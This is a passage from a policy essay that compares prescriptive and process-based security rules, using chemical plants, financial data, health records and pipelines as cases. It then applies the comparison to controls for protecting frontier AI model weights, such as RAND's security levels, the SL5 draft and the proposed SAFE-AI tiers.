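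It also requires a lot of work from the regulator. In 2013, GAO calculated that DHS would need seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans it had not yet begun to examine. DHS could not inspect a site for compliance until it had approved the site's plan. By 2015 DHS was reviewing plans faster, and GAO estimated that it could clear the remaining 900 or so in 9 to 12 months.

DHS's own risk assessments were flawed too. Its early method treated every site as equally vulnerable, whatever its location or defences. It used no threat information for 90% of the high-risk sites and five-year-old information for the rest. When DHS applied a better method, it added 889 sites to the high-risk group and removed 430. GAO also estimated from a random sample that about 4,200 sites had misreported how far a toxic release could reach.

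### Two failures in 3,553 inspections

Between late 2013 and May 2018, DHS carried out 3,553 compliance inspections and ordered corrective action after two of them. Officials said this was because DHS worked with sites to fix problems before they became violations. That may be right, but the low number may also reflect how hard inspectors looked and what they chose to record. According to GAO, DHS still had no documented procedure in 2015 for dealing with a site that broke its approved plan.

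Other penalties were light. From fiscal year 2015 to mid-2018, DHS fined four sites a total of about $38,700 for failing to submit the online survey or a plan that it could approve. A small chance of a fine of several thousand dollars would not worry a chemical company much. Most sites submitted plans anyway, perhaps because DHS could also impose larger penalties, or because companies did not want to have to explain after an attack why they had no plan.

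Cybersecurity was the weakest part. DHS wrote its guidance on meeting the standards in May 2009, and by 2020 it had neither updated the guidance nor set up a process for reviewing it. Sites and inspectors both used the guidance to decide what was good enough, so they were relying on outdated advice, even though the standard itself, "deter cyber sabotage", was general enough to stay current. An outcome-based requirement keeps up with technology only if somebody keeps revising the guidance on how to meet it.

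DHS was also short of people who could judge a cybersecurity plan. In July 2019 it had 136 inspectors but only two expert cyber analysts. Officials estimated that 4% of the 3,300 sites, or about 130, relied heavily on connected computer systems, and inspecting those sites required an analyst's knowledge. The two analysts also reviewed the cybersecurity part of site plans at headquarters. DHS trained some ordinary inspectors for the less complicated sites but did not measure whether the training improved their inspections.

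From 2015, DHS offered a prescriptive option to sites in the two lower-risk tiers. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017) reports that these sites could build a plan from a list of specific security measures and get it approved faster. Few sites chose this option. This is only weak evidence that firms dislike prescriptive rules, because most sites had already been through the ordinary process by then and had no reason to start again.

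No one knows whether any of this made an attack less likely to succeed. In 2018, GAO found that DHS was not measuring how much a site's vulnerability fell after the site had put its planned safeguards in place and inspectors had checked them. DHS agreed to start measuring this, but GAO was still waiting for it to do so in April 2020. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared CFATS with six other American security regimes, including PCI DSS, but could not determine which kind of regime produced the best security because too little performance data is public.

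### The explosion at West, Texas

A fertiliser store in the town of West, Texas, already had a legally required safety plan when ammonium nitrate exploded there in April 2013. The blast killed 15 people and destroyed or badly damaged 193 homes.

Section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act required the plan. Coglianese and Nash (2006) class this section as a management-based strategy, their term for a process-based one. Sites must plan how to manage their hazards, publish a worst-case scenario and report accidents. The store's plan dealt with its ammonia, a toxic gas, because the rule listed that chemical, but the rule did not list ammonium nitrate. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, criticised this gap and recommended that the government add ammonium nitrate to the list.

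The store could therefore have exploded even with a perfect plan for ammonia. Process-based requirements are attractive mainly because they should catch dangers the regulator did not foresee, but at West the duty to plan applied only to dangers the regulator had already listed. An AI law that required developers to plan only for, say, biological weapons and cyberattacks would also leave out any danger the regulator had not foreseen.

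Ammonium nitrate was on the CFATS list, but the store had not filled in the online survey, so DHS did not know it should be inspecting the site. Officials later acknowledged that some other sites might also have failed to report. A firm that does not report escapes the whole process, and it is probably not one of the more careful firms.

Firefighters were among the dead at West, and in 2018 GAO examined what emergency services could find out about high-risk sites. It interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees, whose areas contained 373 such sites. Thirteen of the committees had no access to the programme's data on those sites. More than 200 of the chemicals the programme covers might have been missing from the inventories that companies must give to local officials.

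DHS had good reason to keep the details confidential, since a published list of weak points would help an attacker. But secrecy kept neighbours, journalists and researchers from checking a plan that the inspectors had misjudged. Section 112(r) is more open, and researchers have learned from its accident reports. Speir describes work by Paul Kleindorfer, who found that sites were more likely to have accidents if their parent company carried more debt relative to its equity. A regulator with too few inspectors could use this finding to decide which sites to inspect first. Kleindorfer had not shown that the plans reduced accidents.

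### What happened when the duty ended

Congress gave CFATS only temporary authority and had to keep renewing it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension. An objection in the Senate then blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to the American Coatings Association's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Update*. The authority expired on 28 July.

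According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS) Resources*, the agency can no longer inspect sites, make them report their chemicals or require them to carry out the plans it had approved. It encourages sites to keep their security measures and offers voluntary help. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) quoted Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, as saying that each day without the law brought "greater and greater risk".

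When the law lapsed, thousands of sites no longer had to follow their approved plans. Nobody has figures on how many kept their fences, alarms and guards, because CISA lost its power to inspect on the same day. Those figures would have helped show what difference the law had made. If sites dropped these measures, the law had been keeping them in place. If sites kept them, perhaps they would have had them anyway, or the law had changed their habits for good.

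The government also stopped checking workers at these sites for links to terrorism. In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* recommended that DHS offer companies a voluntary way to have staff checked, which suggests that Congress had still not restored the compulsory checks after three years.

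## Regulators that changed approach: financial data, health records and pipelines

Congress let the chemical-plant programme lapse without replacing it. Other American regulators have rewritten their security rules, or proposed to, and have had to explain what was wrong with the old versions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added named controls to a process-based rule for financial firms, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has proposed a similar change for health records. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did the opposite, replacing a prescriptive directive for pipelines with an outcome-based one after a year. Their reasons concern how closely a regulator can supervise firms as much as how fast technology changes.

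### The Safeguards Rule before and after 2021

The Safeguards Rule protects customer information held by financial firms that are not banks, such as mortgage lenders, payday lenders, debt collectors and tax preparers. The FTC issued it in 2002 with the votes of all five commissioners. It required each firm to "identify reasonably foreseeable internal and external risks" to that information, assess whether its safeguards were sufficient and run a security programme suited to its size. The rule did not name any controls. The Commission wanted it to suit a very diverse group of firms, including small ones with little expertise.

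The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) kept the risk assessment but added specific controls. A firm must now "protect by encryption all customer information" that it stores or sends over outside networks. It must also "implement multi-factor authentication for any individual accessing any information system", which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It must put one person, the Qualified Individual, in charge of security. Unless it monitors its systems continuously, it must test them with a simulated break-in every year and scan them for known flaws every six months.

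The FTC still calls the rule "process-based" and regards only encryption and multi-factor login as more prescriptive than the rest. That is mostly fair, since the rule requires firms to adopt procedures for managing changes to their systems, for example, without specifying those procedures. But the fixed testing intervals are also prescriptive, as is a new duty to delete customer information two years after its last use unless the firm has a good reason to keep it.

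### Why the FTC named two controls

Several industry groups told the FTC that firms should encrypt data only when their own risk assessment called for it. Two of the comments pointed out that federal guidelines for banks took roughly that approach to stored data. The FTC replied that bank examiners visit regularly and can judge whether a bank's choices are sensible. The Commission cannot examine every firm it regulates, so it needed a rule that firms could follow without speaking to an official, and it decided that encryption should be the default.

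This is a better argument for a prescriptive requirement than a general complaint about vagueness is. The firms' logins and stored files are much alike, and no examiner was going to read their plans. Both facts favor a common list of controls, even though a group that includes payday lenders and tax preparers might seem too varied for one by Coglianese and Lazer's test.

Critics also warned that the named controls would go out of date. Cisco, which makes network equipment, agreed that multi-factor login was good practice but argued that a rule requiring it could one day leave firms with inadequate protection. The FTC responded by defining the control by its principle. A firm must combine at least two kinds of proof, such as something the user knows and something the user has, but can choose the technology. It refused to list text-message codes as an approved example, because firms might then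 use them without considering the risks.

The FTC's first definition of encryption was so loose that a firm could have claimed to encrypt data by scrambling it in a way that a common program could reverse. The final definition requires encryption to be "consistent with current cryptographic standards", so the duty becomes stricter as those standards improve, without a new rule. The FTC did not require firms to encrypt data while it is in use, because too few firms had adopted the technology for this.

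A firm can also use substitutes for the two named controls. If encryption is infeasible, the Qualified Individual can approve another effective control. For multi-factor login, the substitute must be at least reasonably equivalent, and the Qualified Individual must approve it in writing. For example, if a lender's old accounting program accepts only a password, the Qualified Individual could decide in an afternoon to run it on a single computer in a locked room, with no outside connection. The FTC would review that decision only if it investigated the firm, perhaps after a breach. The firm therefore doesn't have to wait for the regulator's permission, but the rule relies on the honesty and competence of someone the firm pays.

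Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers do not have to write down their risk assessment, run the scheduled tests, prepare a written incident plan or report to their board every year. They must still encrypt data and use multi-factor login. As with PCI DSS, the exemptions for the smallest firms cover more of the risk process than of the prescribed controls. That makes sense if a small tax office can switch on encryption in its software but would struggle to write a useful risk assessment.

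The FTC also considered treating compliance with an outside standard as compliance with its own rule. One anonymous commenter proposed ISO 27001. The FTC declined, partly because it would have had to keep checking that the standard was still good enough. In an investigation, it would also have had to verify for itself that the firm had followed the standard, so a certificate would have saved it little work.

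### The dissent

Two of the FTC's five commissioners opposed the change from the start. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips and Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019), they objected that the proposal "trades flexibility for a more prescriptive approach" and could handicap small firms and new entrants. They also voted against the final version, which the FTC adopted three to two.

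Phillips and Wilson's best point was that the FTC had too little evidence for its proposal. The FTC had based much of it on a New York State regulation that was then two years old, and they wrote that "we do not have data about the impact and efficacy of those regulations". Some of the new requirements also came from failings the FTC had found in its own investigations, but they noted that some of those cases involved firms outside the rule and might not reflect a wider trend. This is a kind of selection effect, because a regulator mostly investigates firms where something has gone wrong. If nine out of ten investigated firms lacked multi-factor login, the FTC would still need to know how many other firms lacked it before concluding that its absence led to breaches.

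By 2021 the FTC had more evidence, including from a workshop with about 20 security experts, and it considered that evidence strong. The experts' support is a good reason to think that encryption and multi-factor login are worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how many breaches a rule requiring them would prevent.

Phillips and Wilson also feared that a growing list of procedures would dilute a firm's core security work. That worry is reasonable for annual board reports but less so for the two named controls, which most experts consider core security work. They suggested that the FTC explain what it expected through speeches, reports and published comments on its cases. That would have preserved flexibility, but firms that had ignored a binding rule seem unlikely to follow non-binding guidance.

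The car dealers' association objected to the plan to put one person in charge, arguing that better accountability does not improve security. The FTC disagreed and cited the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, where attackers obtained the data of millions of people. A congressional committee found that the failure was partly due to two people sharing responsibility for security while reporting to different executives. Equifax is one case, studied with hindsight, but it at least illustrates one way poor management can leave a known flaw unfixed.

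### "Addressable" safeguards for health records

The HIPAA Security Rule dates from 2003 and covers electronic health records held by health plans, most health-care providers and their contractors. It classes each of its detailed requirements as "required" or "addressable", and encryption is addressable. A hospital must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances and use it if so. If not, the hospital must document why and adopt an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable and appropriate. A hospital can therefore comply without using encryption or a substitute, provided its reasoning is sound.

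HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would end this distinction and make almost everything compulsory. It would require encryption and multi-factor login, with limited exceptions. The HHS fact sheet also lists anti-malware software, network segmentation, a vulnerability scan every six months and a penetration test every year. Organisations would need written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours of losing them.

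HHS argues that the encryption duty would change little for most organisations, because most software now includes encryption and cheap products cover the rest. A hospital that assessed the matter honestly should already have concluded that encryption was reasonable. Yet in a 2021 survey of health-care security staff, only half said their organisation encrypted data in transit throughout. The assessment has become a formality for careful hospitals, while careless ones use it as an excuse not to encrypt.

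HHS's main evidence is that many organisations never did the risk work the flexible rule depends on. In 2016–17 it audited 166 health plans, providers and similar organisations, and 41 contractors. Only 14% of the first group and 17% of the contractors were substantially meeting their duty to analyse risks. Performance on managing those risks was worse, with 94% of the first group and 88% of the contractors failing to do enough. HHS blames thin margins, weak competition and senior managers who know little about security. Many organisations were still running software that its makers no longer updated.

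These figures measure compliance, and they also give reason to doubt the proposal, because an organisation that has ignored a duty to analyse risk for two decades might ignore a duty to encrypt as well. HHS could, however, prove a failure to encrypt more easily. An investigator can establish in minutes that a laptop was unencrypted, whereas a dispute about whether a risk analysis was "accurate and thorough" can go on for years.

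A federal appeals court added to the department's concern when it ruled against HHS's action over encryption at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The rule required "a mechanism" to encrypt data, but the court held that it did not say how effective the mechanism must be. The court suggested that a signed promise from staff to encrypt their portable devices could count as one. HHS disagrees with that reading but wants new wording to rule it out. Vague wording can therefore weaken a rule in court even when the regulator is sure of its meaning.

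As well as prescriptive controls, HHS wants three parts of a management system, which are a written inventory of equipment, a map of how health data moves through the network and a more detailed risk analysis. The proposal would also add an annual compliance audit. The department seems to have concluded that the old process requirements were too loose, but that organisations still need a process.

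HHS has not yet made the change. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reported that the department had moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long term" action. Until then, the existing rule still applies, including its addressable safeguards. Under the proposal, hospitals would have to meet most requirements within 240 days of the final rule's publication. Even on the new schedule, they would have until about March 2028, more than three years after HHS published the proposal, which mostly names controls already in common use.

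### What hospital data show about buying security

Two studies of American hospitals bear on whether compulsory controls would help. According to Gandal and colleagues, Angst and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested beforehand were less likely to have a later breach.

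The two results are compatible because hospitals, like the Israeli firms, may buy protection after a breach. Kwon and Johnson's separation by date addresses much of that problem, but good management could still explain part of the benefit they found.

Kwon and Johnson also found that early investment did more good when hospitals made it voluntarily than under outside pressure. Angst and colleagues found that security spending did less to prevent breaches at hospitals that adopted security technology symbolically, to look respectable, without building it into their daily work. This decoupling can happen with a purchased control as easily as with a certificate.

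HHS should therefore expect less from compulsory encryption than voluntary adopters have gained from it. How much less probably depends on the control. An encrypted laptop is just as hard for a thief to read if the hospital resents the rule, but software that watches for intruders does little if nobody responds to its alerts. The hospitals that invested voluntarily may also have been better run, in which case the gap is weaker evidence about mandates than it appears.

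### Pipelines: from named controls to results

In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, to shut down its pipeline for several days, and some filling stations ran out of petrol. TSA, which is responsible for pipeline security, had until then relied largely on voluntary guidelines. In July it issued a directive ordering the operators of the most important pipelines to adopt specific controls by set deadlines. It used emergency powers, which let it skip the public comment period that the FTC and HHS had to hold.

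Operators objected that the controls did not fit their equipment. Unlike an office computer, a computer that runs pumps and valves may have to work for months without restarting to install a security update. An update that the manufacturer has not tested could also interrupt the flow of fuel. Some of this equipment is decades old and cannot support modern logins. Indiana University's researchers found the same difference between office and industrial computers when they adapted their short list of safeguards to industrial systems.

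An operator could ask TSA to approve an alternative, but approval was slow. While it waited, the operator might have to either miss a deadline or install something it believed could disrupt the pipeline. If many operators need an exception to the same requirement, the regulator ends up reviewing each company's security anyway, as the deadline approaches.

TSA replaced the directive in July 2022. The new version required operators to achieve results, such as keeping the pipeline's control systems operating safely if attackers got into the office network, and vice versa. Operators also had to control access, detect intrusions and reduce the risk from unpatched software. Each operator wrote a plan for achieving these results, and once TSA had approved the plan, inspectors could hold the operator to it. The chemical-plant programme had worked in much the same way.

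Operators therefore still needed TSA's approval, but they could now present their whole system at once instead of seeking a separate exception for each control that did not fit. TSA could manage the reviews because the directive covered only about a hundred operators, far fewer than the thousands of sites that had overwhelmed the chemical-plant programme.

Named controls may still have been useful to pipeline companies. Colonial's chief executive told the Senate that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Multi-factor login, an ordinary office safeguard, might well have stopped them without affecting any pumps. TSA's first directive went wrong mainly where it applied such rules to specialised equipment. A narrower directive might have named controls for remote access and office computers and specified only the required results for everything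 else.

### When each kind of failure is likely

The table sets out what prompted each change and who can let a firm use a different control.

| | Problem with the earlier rule | Change | Who approves a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Rule | Too little guidance for firms that the FTC cannot examine | Named controls added to a risk process in 2021 | The firm's Qualified Individual |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Neglected risk analysis, underinvestment and wording that a court read narrowly | Nearly all safeguards compulsory, proposed in 2025 but not final | Nobody case by case; the rule itself would list exceptions |
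| Pipeline directive | Controls unsuited to industrial equipment, and slow approval of alternatives | Results and an approved plan since 2022 | TSA, as part of the operator's plan |

The two sets of complaints conflict less than they seem to, because the agencies regulate different kinds of organisations. The FTC and HHS regulate large numbers of organisations, inspect few of them, and want controls that nearly all of them can buy. TSA regulated few enough operators to review every plan, and their equipment was too unusual for a common list of controls to suit them well.

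Frontier AI, like the pipeline industry, has few enough firms that a regulator could read every developer's plan, provided it hired people able to judge them. But having few firms does not guarantee honest planning, and the health-care audits show how widely organisations can neglect a risk process when they expect little scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues, whose case studies included health care, found that security gaps were more frequent where verification, enforcement or the regulator's own capacity was weak.

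A prescriptive rule is much less risky if the regulator can fix it quickly. The FTC first asked for comments on the Safeguards Rule in September 2016 and published the new version in December 2021. TSA corrected its directive in a year because it did not have to follow the same procedure. TSA's first directive would have done more damage if it had been as slow to change as HIPAA.

The FTC shortened the wait differently, by tying its encryption requirement to current standards. That works when a competent outside body keeps the standards up to date. It would not have helped TSA, because the problem there was that the controls did not suit the type of equipment, not that they were out of date.

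### Whether harm fell

There is not yet a good before-and-after measurement of harm for any of these changes. For health records, no comparison is possible because the new rule is not in force. HHS does have a long series of breach reports under the existing rule. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of reported breaches doubled, and the number of people affected rose by 950%, to more than 160 million. The average reported breach in 2023 therefore affected about five times as many people as in 2018.

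HHS attributes this partly to health systems now being connected to one another, so that an intruder on one workstation can reach millions of records. The problem grew while firms had discretion, but the figures do not show that discretion caused it, because criminals were also attacking more organisations of every kind.

If HHS finishes the rule, a researcher could learn more by comparing two groups of hospitals than by comparing the totals. Hospitals that already encrypted everything would have little to change, while those that had judged encryption unnecessary would have to start. If breaches then fell more in the second group, the rule would be a plausible cause. The researcher would need each hospital's records of its existing safeguards, which HHS could collect before the rule takes effect.

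The FTC did not even have a series of breach reports from before its change. Its *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023) required firms to report breaches involving at least 500 consumers, but only from May 2024, after the named controls had come into force. State governments had older records, but their laws differ on what a firm must report, and some states do not publish the reports they receive.

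The Commission first proposed requiring a report only if misuse of the data had happened or was reasonably likely. It dropped that test partly because a firm could have avoided reporting by underestimating the likelihood. A firm must now report if someone acquires unencrypted customer information without permission. This makes the reporting data more reliable, but a theft of encrypted files does not count unless the thief also got the key. Reports could fall because more firms encrypt, even if break-ins are just as common. Customers would be better off, since thieves could not read the files, but the drop would not show whether multi-factor login keeps intruders out.

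Researchers could use the 5,000-consumer exemption to test part of the FTC rule. Firms just above and just below the threshold should be similar, and both must encrypt data and use multi-factor login. Only those above it must write down their risk assessments, run scheduled tests and prepare incident plans. A lower rate of reported breaches above the threshold would suggest that these duties prevent breaches that the named controls alone do not, though the comparison could be skewed if smaller firms are worse at noticing breaches.

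Pipelines are the hardest case to judge, because attacks that stop the fuel are so rare that several years without one would have been likely under either directive. TSA could count intrusions caught before they reached a control system, or test whether operators can still run their pumps with the office network switched off. The test would show whether an operator had achieved one of the results the 2022 directive requires.

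## Protecting model weights: a control list for AI developers

Protecting model weights is the part of frontier AI safety that most resembles ordinary information security, so a list of named controls should be most likely to work here. Like a pipeline company, a frontier developer runs specialised equipment alongside ordinary office computers. However, the AI chips that run its models are less familiar to defenders, and a foreign intelligence service may want to steal the weights. Researchers have written detailed lists of controls since 2024, but there is little public evidence of how far developers follow them.

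### Five levels of attacker

The best-known list is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024). They define five security levels by the kind of attacker a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack many targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
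| SL4 | Intelligence agencies and leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

To decide which controls belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A control against a method went into the lowest level whose attacker had a score above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for every attacker up to SL3, so developers need to guard against them only at SL4 and SL5.

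These ratings are the experts' judgements, mostly about an attack on an average technology company with basic security. They therefore indicate which attacks a developer should prepare for, but not how well SL3 controls would stop them. The lower levels are also better supported than the upper ones. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states, and several who had worked on national security said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

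### From SL2 to SL3

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 must also have all the controls in SL1 and SL2. The table gives some of RAND's examples.

| | SL2 | SL3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops | Central storage on dedicated devices |
| Access | Login with a physical security key | Access only through software that makes copying hard, with approval from more than one person |
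| Staff | Regular compulsory security training | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Testing | Compulsory outside reviews | Attacks by an elite outside team that can read the designs and code |

SL3 makes it harder than SL2 for a bribed engineer to steal the weights. At SL2, an engineer with a valid account and a physical key may be able to copy the weights and leave only a log entry behind. RAND acknowledges that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the engineer can use the model through a restricted program but can't open the file that holds the weights, and a colleague has to approve anything sensitive. The engineer would therefore need an accomplice or a flaw in the program to steal the weights.

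RAND places its list closer to the prescriptive approach, though it does not offer the list as a complete standard. It explains that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own needs. That may be reasonable when a firm mainly risks its own money, but the public would suffer much of the harm from a stolen frontier model, and firms left to themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of how much security is enough. As with the CIS Controls, some items on the list are process-based. SL3 requires a risk register, for instance, and a developer could keep one without ever acting on it.

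### Work on the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning the top level into a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft is mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and would get much of a model's value from using it internally.

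Such a developer would keep its weights in a "Weight Enclave", a group of computers in a single building with no internet connection. Only tested and signed code could run there, and hardware would cap how much data could leave each second.

The cap works because weights are so large. Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. With a cap of one megabit a second, that would take 185 days, yet the enclave could still send out around 20,000 words of text a second. These numbers are only an illustration. Thiergart and colleagues leave the cap to the developer, because the right cap depends on the size of the model. A law that fixed it at one megabit a second would protect less as developers learned to build smaller models with the same abilities, since a thief could copy weights a tenth of the size in under three weeks.

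Other SL5 controls take years to arrange, such as shielded buildings and AI chips whose memory can't be read by the computer they are plugged into. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A process-based rule could fail here if it let a developer wait to start building until its own risk assessment showed a need, because the controls would not be ready in time. This is a good reason to name some controls early, even while their details are uncertain.

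Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Their draft allows a developer's own security chief to certify its buildings, but they leave open whether such certification means much. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, which should make the controls more practical, but contributing did not commit either company to adopting them.

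RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its scheme for model weights to the techniques that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways to steal these techniques and proposes five security levels for protecting them. Some techniques are simple enough to explain in a short conversation, so a cap on data leaving a building will not stop them from leaking. If a rival can use stolen techniques to train an equally dangerous model, protecting the weights alone will not contain that capability.

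### NIST's overlays

The US government's list is less far along. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which the SL5 draft also builds on. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls" with added guidance. One of the five planned overlays is for AI developers, and the project covers model weights.

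NIST aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. By 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed no public draft of any overlay. NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For the developer overlay, NIST (2025) proposed linking the catalogue to its guidance on secure software and the misuse of models, "resources pending".

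The overlays will also be optional, and organisations can adopt only the parts they want. An overlay for developers would still be useful, because a legislator could make it compulsory instead of writing a new list. But the project has gone more than a year without a public draft, so it may be too slow to keep a list current for an industry that changes within months.

### Seventeen interviews and a hybrid proposal

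Mitch and colleagues, also at RAND, studied how a government or industry body could get developers to adopt such controls. Between January and March 2025 they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They also examined American security regimes in other industries. They count seven, but their overview lists eight: those for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified information, other sensitive defence information, government cloud services, health records and payment cards.

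One interview study sorts security requirements into four types: prescriptive, outcome-based, risk-informed and hybrid. A risk-informed requirement is close to a process-based one, because it makes a firm assess its own threats and adopt stronger safeguards if it faces greater risks. The interviewees disagreed about which type was best. One security manager liked the prescriptive rules for classified information because they were unambiguous, while others found such rules too rigid. A rule that requires a perimeter fence, for example, makes little sense for a university laboratory on an open campus.

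Mitch and colleagues couldn't name the most secure type because there was too little public data, and the interviews don't make up for that shortage. The interviews included relatively few current employees of AI developers, and some officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

The Department of Defense at first let contractors attest that they had put its required controls in place. When auditors checked a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that the controls were not consistently in place. Two-factor login, for example, was sometimes missing. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. The SL5 draft would also let developers certify their own buildings, so it could lead to similar gaps in compliance.

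The strictest of their proposals is a hybrid called SAFE-AI. Congress would create a regulator and sort developers into tiers by the amount of computation used to train their models:

- **Above 10²⁶ operations:** the developer must have a set of named controls, roughly at SL3, and must also achieve results at SL3 or SL4, such as preventing skilled state attackers from copying its weights. It writes a security plan for the regulator to approve, and government hackers test its defences.
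- **From 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations:** the developer must have the named controls and pass a yearly audit.
- **Below 10²³ operations:** the developer registers its models and certifies its own compliance with the named controls.

This division fits what happened with pipelines, where named controls suited office computers better than specialised equipment. The government's test attacks are probably the most valuable part, because a regulator can't see directly whether a developer has prevented theft.

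The tiers are weaker because they depend on how much computation training takes. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, a model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations will need only 2 × 10²⁵. Its developer would then drop to the middle tier and no longer face the government's test attacks, although stolen weights would be just as dangerous. The regulator would have to keep lowering the thresholds or base the tiers on tests of what each model can do.

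Mitch and colleagues describe three other schemes: security conditions for federal contracts, an industry-run certificate and voluntary cooperation. They expect SAFE-AI to give the most security and cost the industry the most, but these are their own estimates, since no country has run the four schemes side by side.

### What developers disclose

Developers often publish their security goals but rarely disclose exactly which controls they use. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI safety, compared the published frameworks of several companies. It used versions from April to September 2025, and developers revise their frameworks often.

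Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to using RAND's levels. It recommends security generally in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, without specifying the controls. Anthropic's framework states which attackers its security standard covers and which it doesn't, and requires access controls and monitoring. OpenAI gives only illustrative examples of security controls, and Meta has no fixed set. The measures the Institute lists for xAI, such as safety training and filters, mostly concern how a model behaves and would do little to prevent theft of the weights.

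The Institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. All three have published the weights of many of their models, and those weights don't need protection from theft because anyone can download them. The companies would still need to protect any stronger models they keep private.

None of this shows whether a developer meets its target level. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A developer that kept its strongest model's weights this way would not even meet SL2.

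Google DeepMind says it doesn't name controls because it expects the measures needed for each level "to evolve substantially". RAND adds that security teams have information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. Both reasons have some force, and an attacker would benefit from knowing which device guards a particular network link. But a developer could disclose that two people must approve access to its weights without helping a thief much. It could show the sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, as chemical plants did, and publish a new list whenever its controls changed. Vague commitments also benefit developers in a way neither explanation mentions, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken them.

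### When a named algorithm fails

The best evidence for Google DeepMind's point that controls change comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately exposed flaws in some cryptographic algorithms now used to secure internet traffic. Because the flaws are mathematical, firms will need to replace the affected algorithms. The companies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

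A law might require developers to encrypt weights with a particular algorithm whenever they send them between data centres. If that algorithm proved weak, a developer could expose its weights while complying, and would technically break the law by switching early. The FTC took more than five years to revise its Safeguards Rule. At that pace, a corrected law would arrive in early 2032, almost five years after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have switched. In the meantime, attackers could record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later.

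Like the FTC's encryption rule, the SL5 draft avoids part of this problem by referring to an outside standard. It requires the devices that encrypt traffic between sites to have passed testing under FIPS 140-3, NIST's standard for cryptographic equipment. It also requires two such devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that one supplier's mistake does not expose the data. But the second device adds little protection if both use the same algorithm and that algorithm is broken. A revised control could require the two devices to use algorithms based on different mathematics.

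A process-based rule would not have worked better, because developers cannot properly assess a weakness that nobody has described to them, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods so that attackers can't copy them. But a developer can follow an instruction to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards by June 2027, and an inspector can confirm this by reading the developer's settings. Coglianese and Lazer's argument for process-based rules rests on the assumption that the government knows less than the firms it regulates. Here, the two companies had told the US government about the flaws, so it knew more than almost every other firm, and it was sensible to name the replacement.

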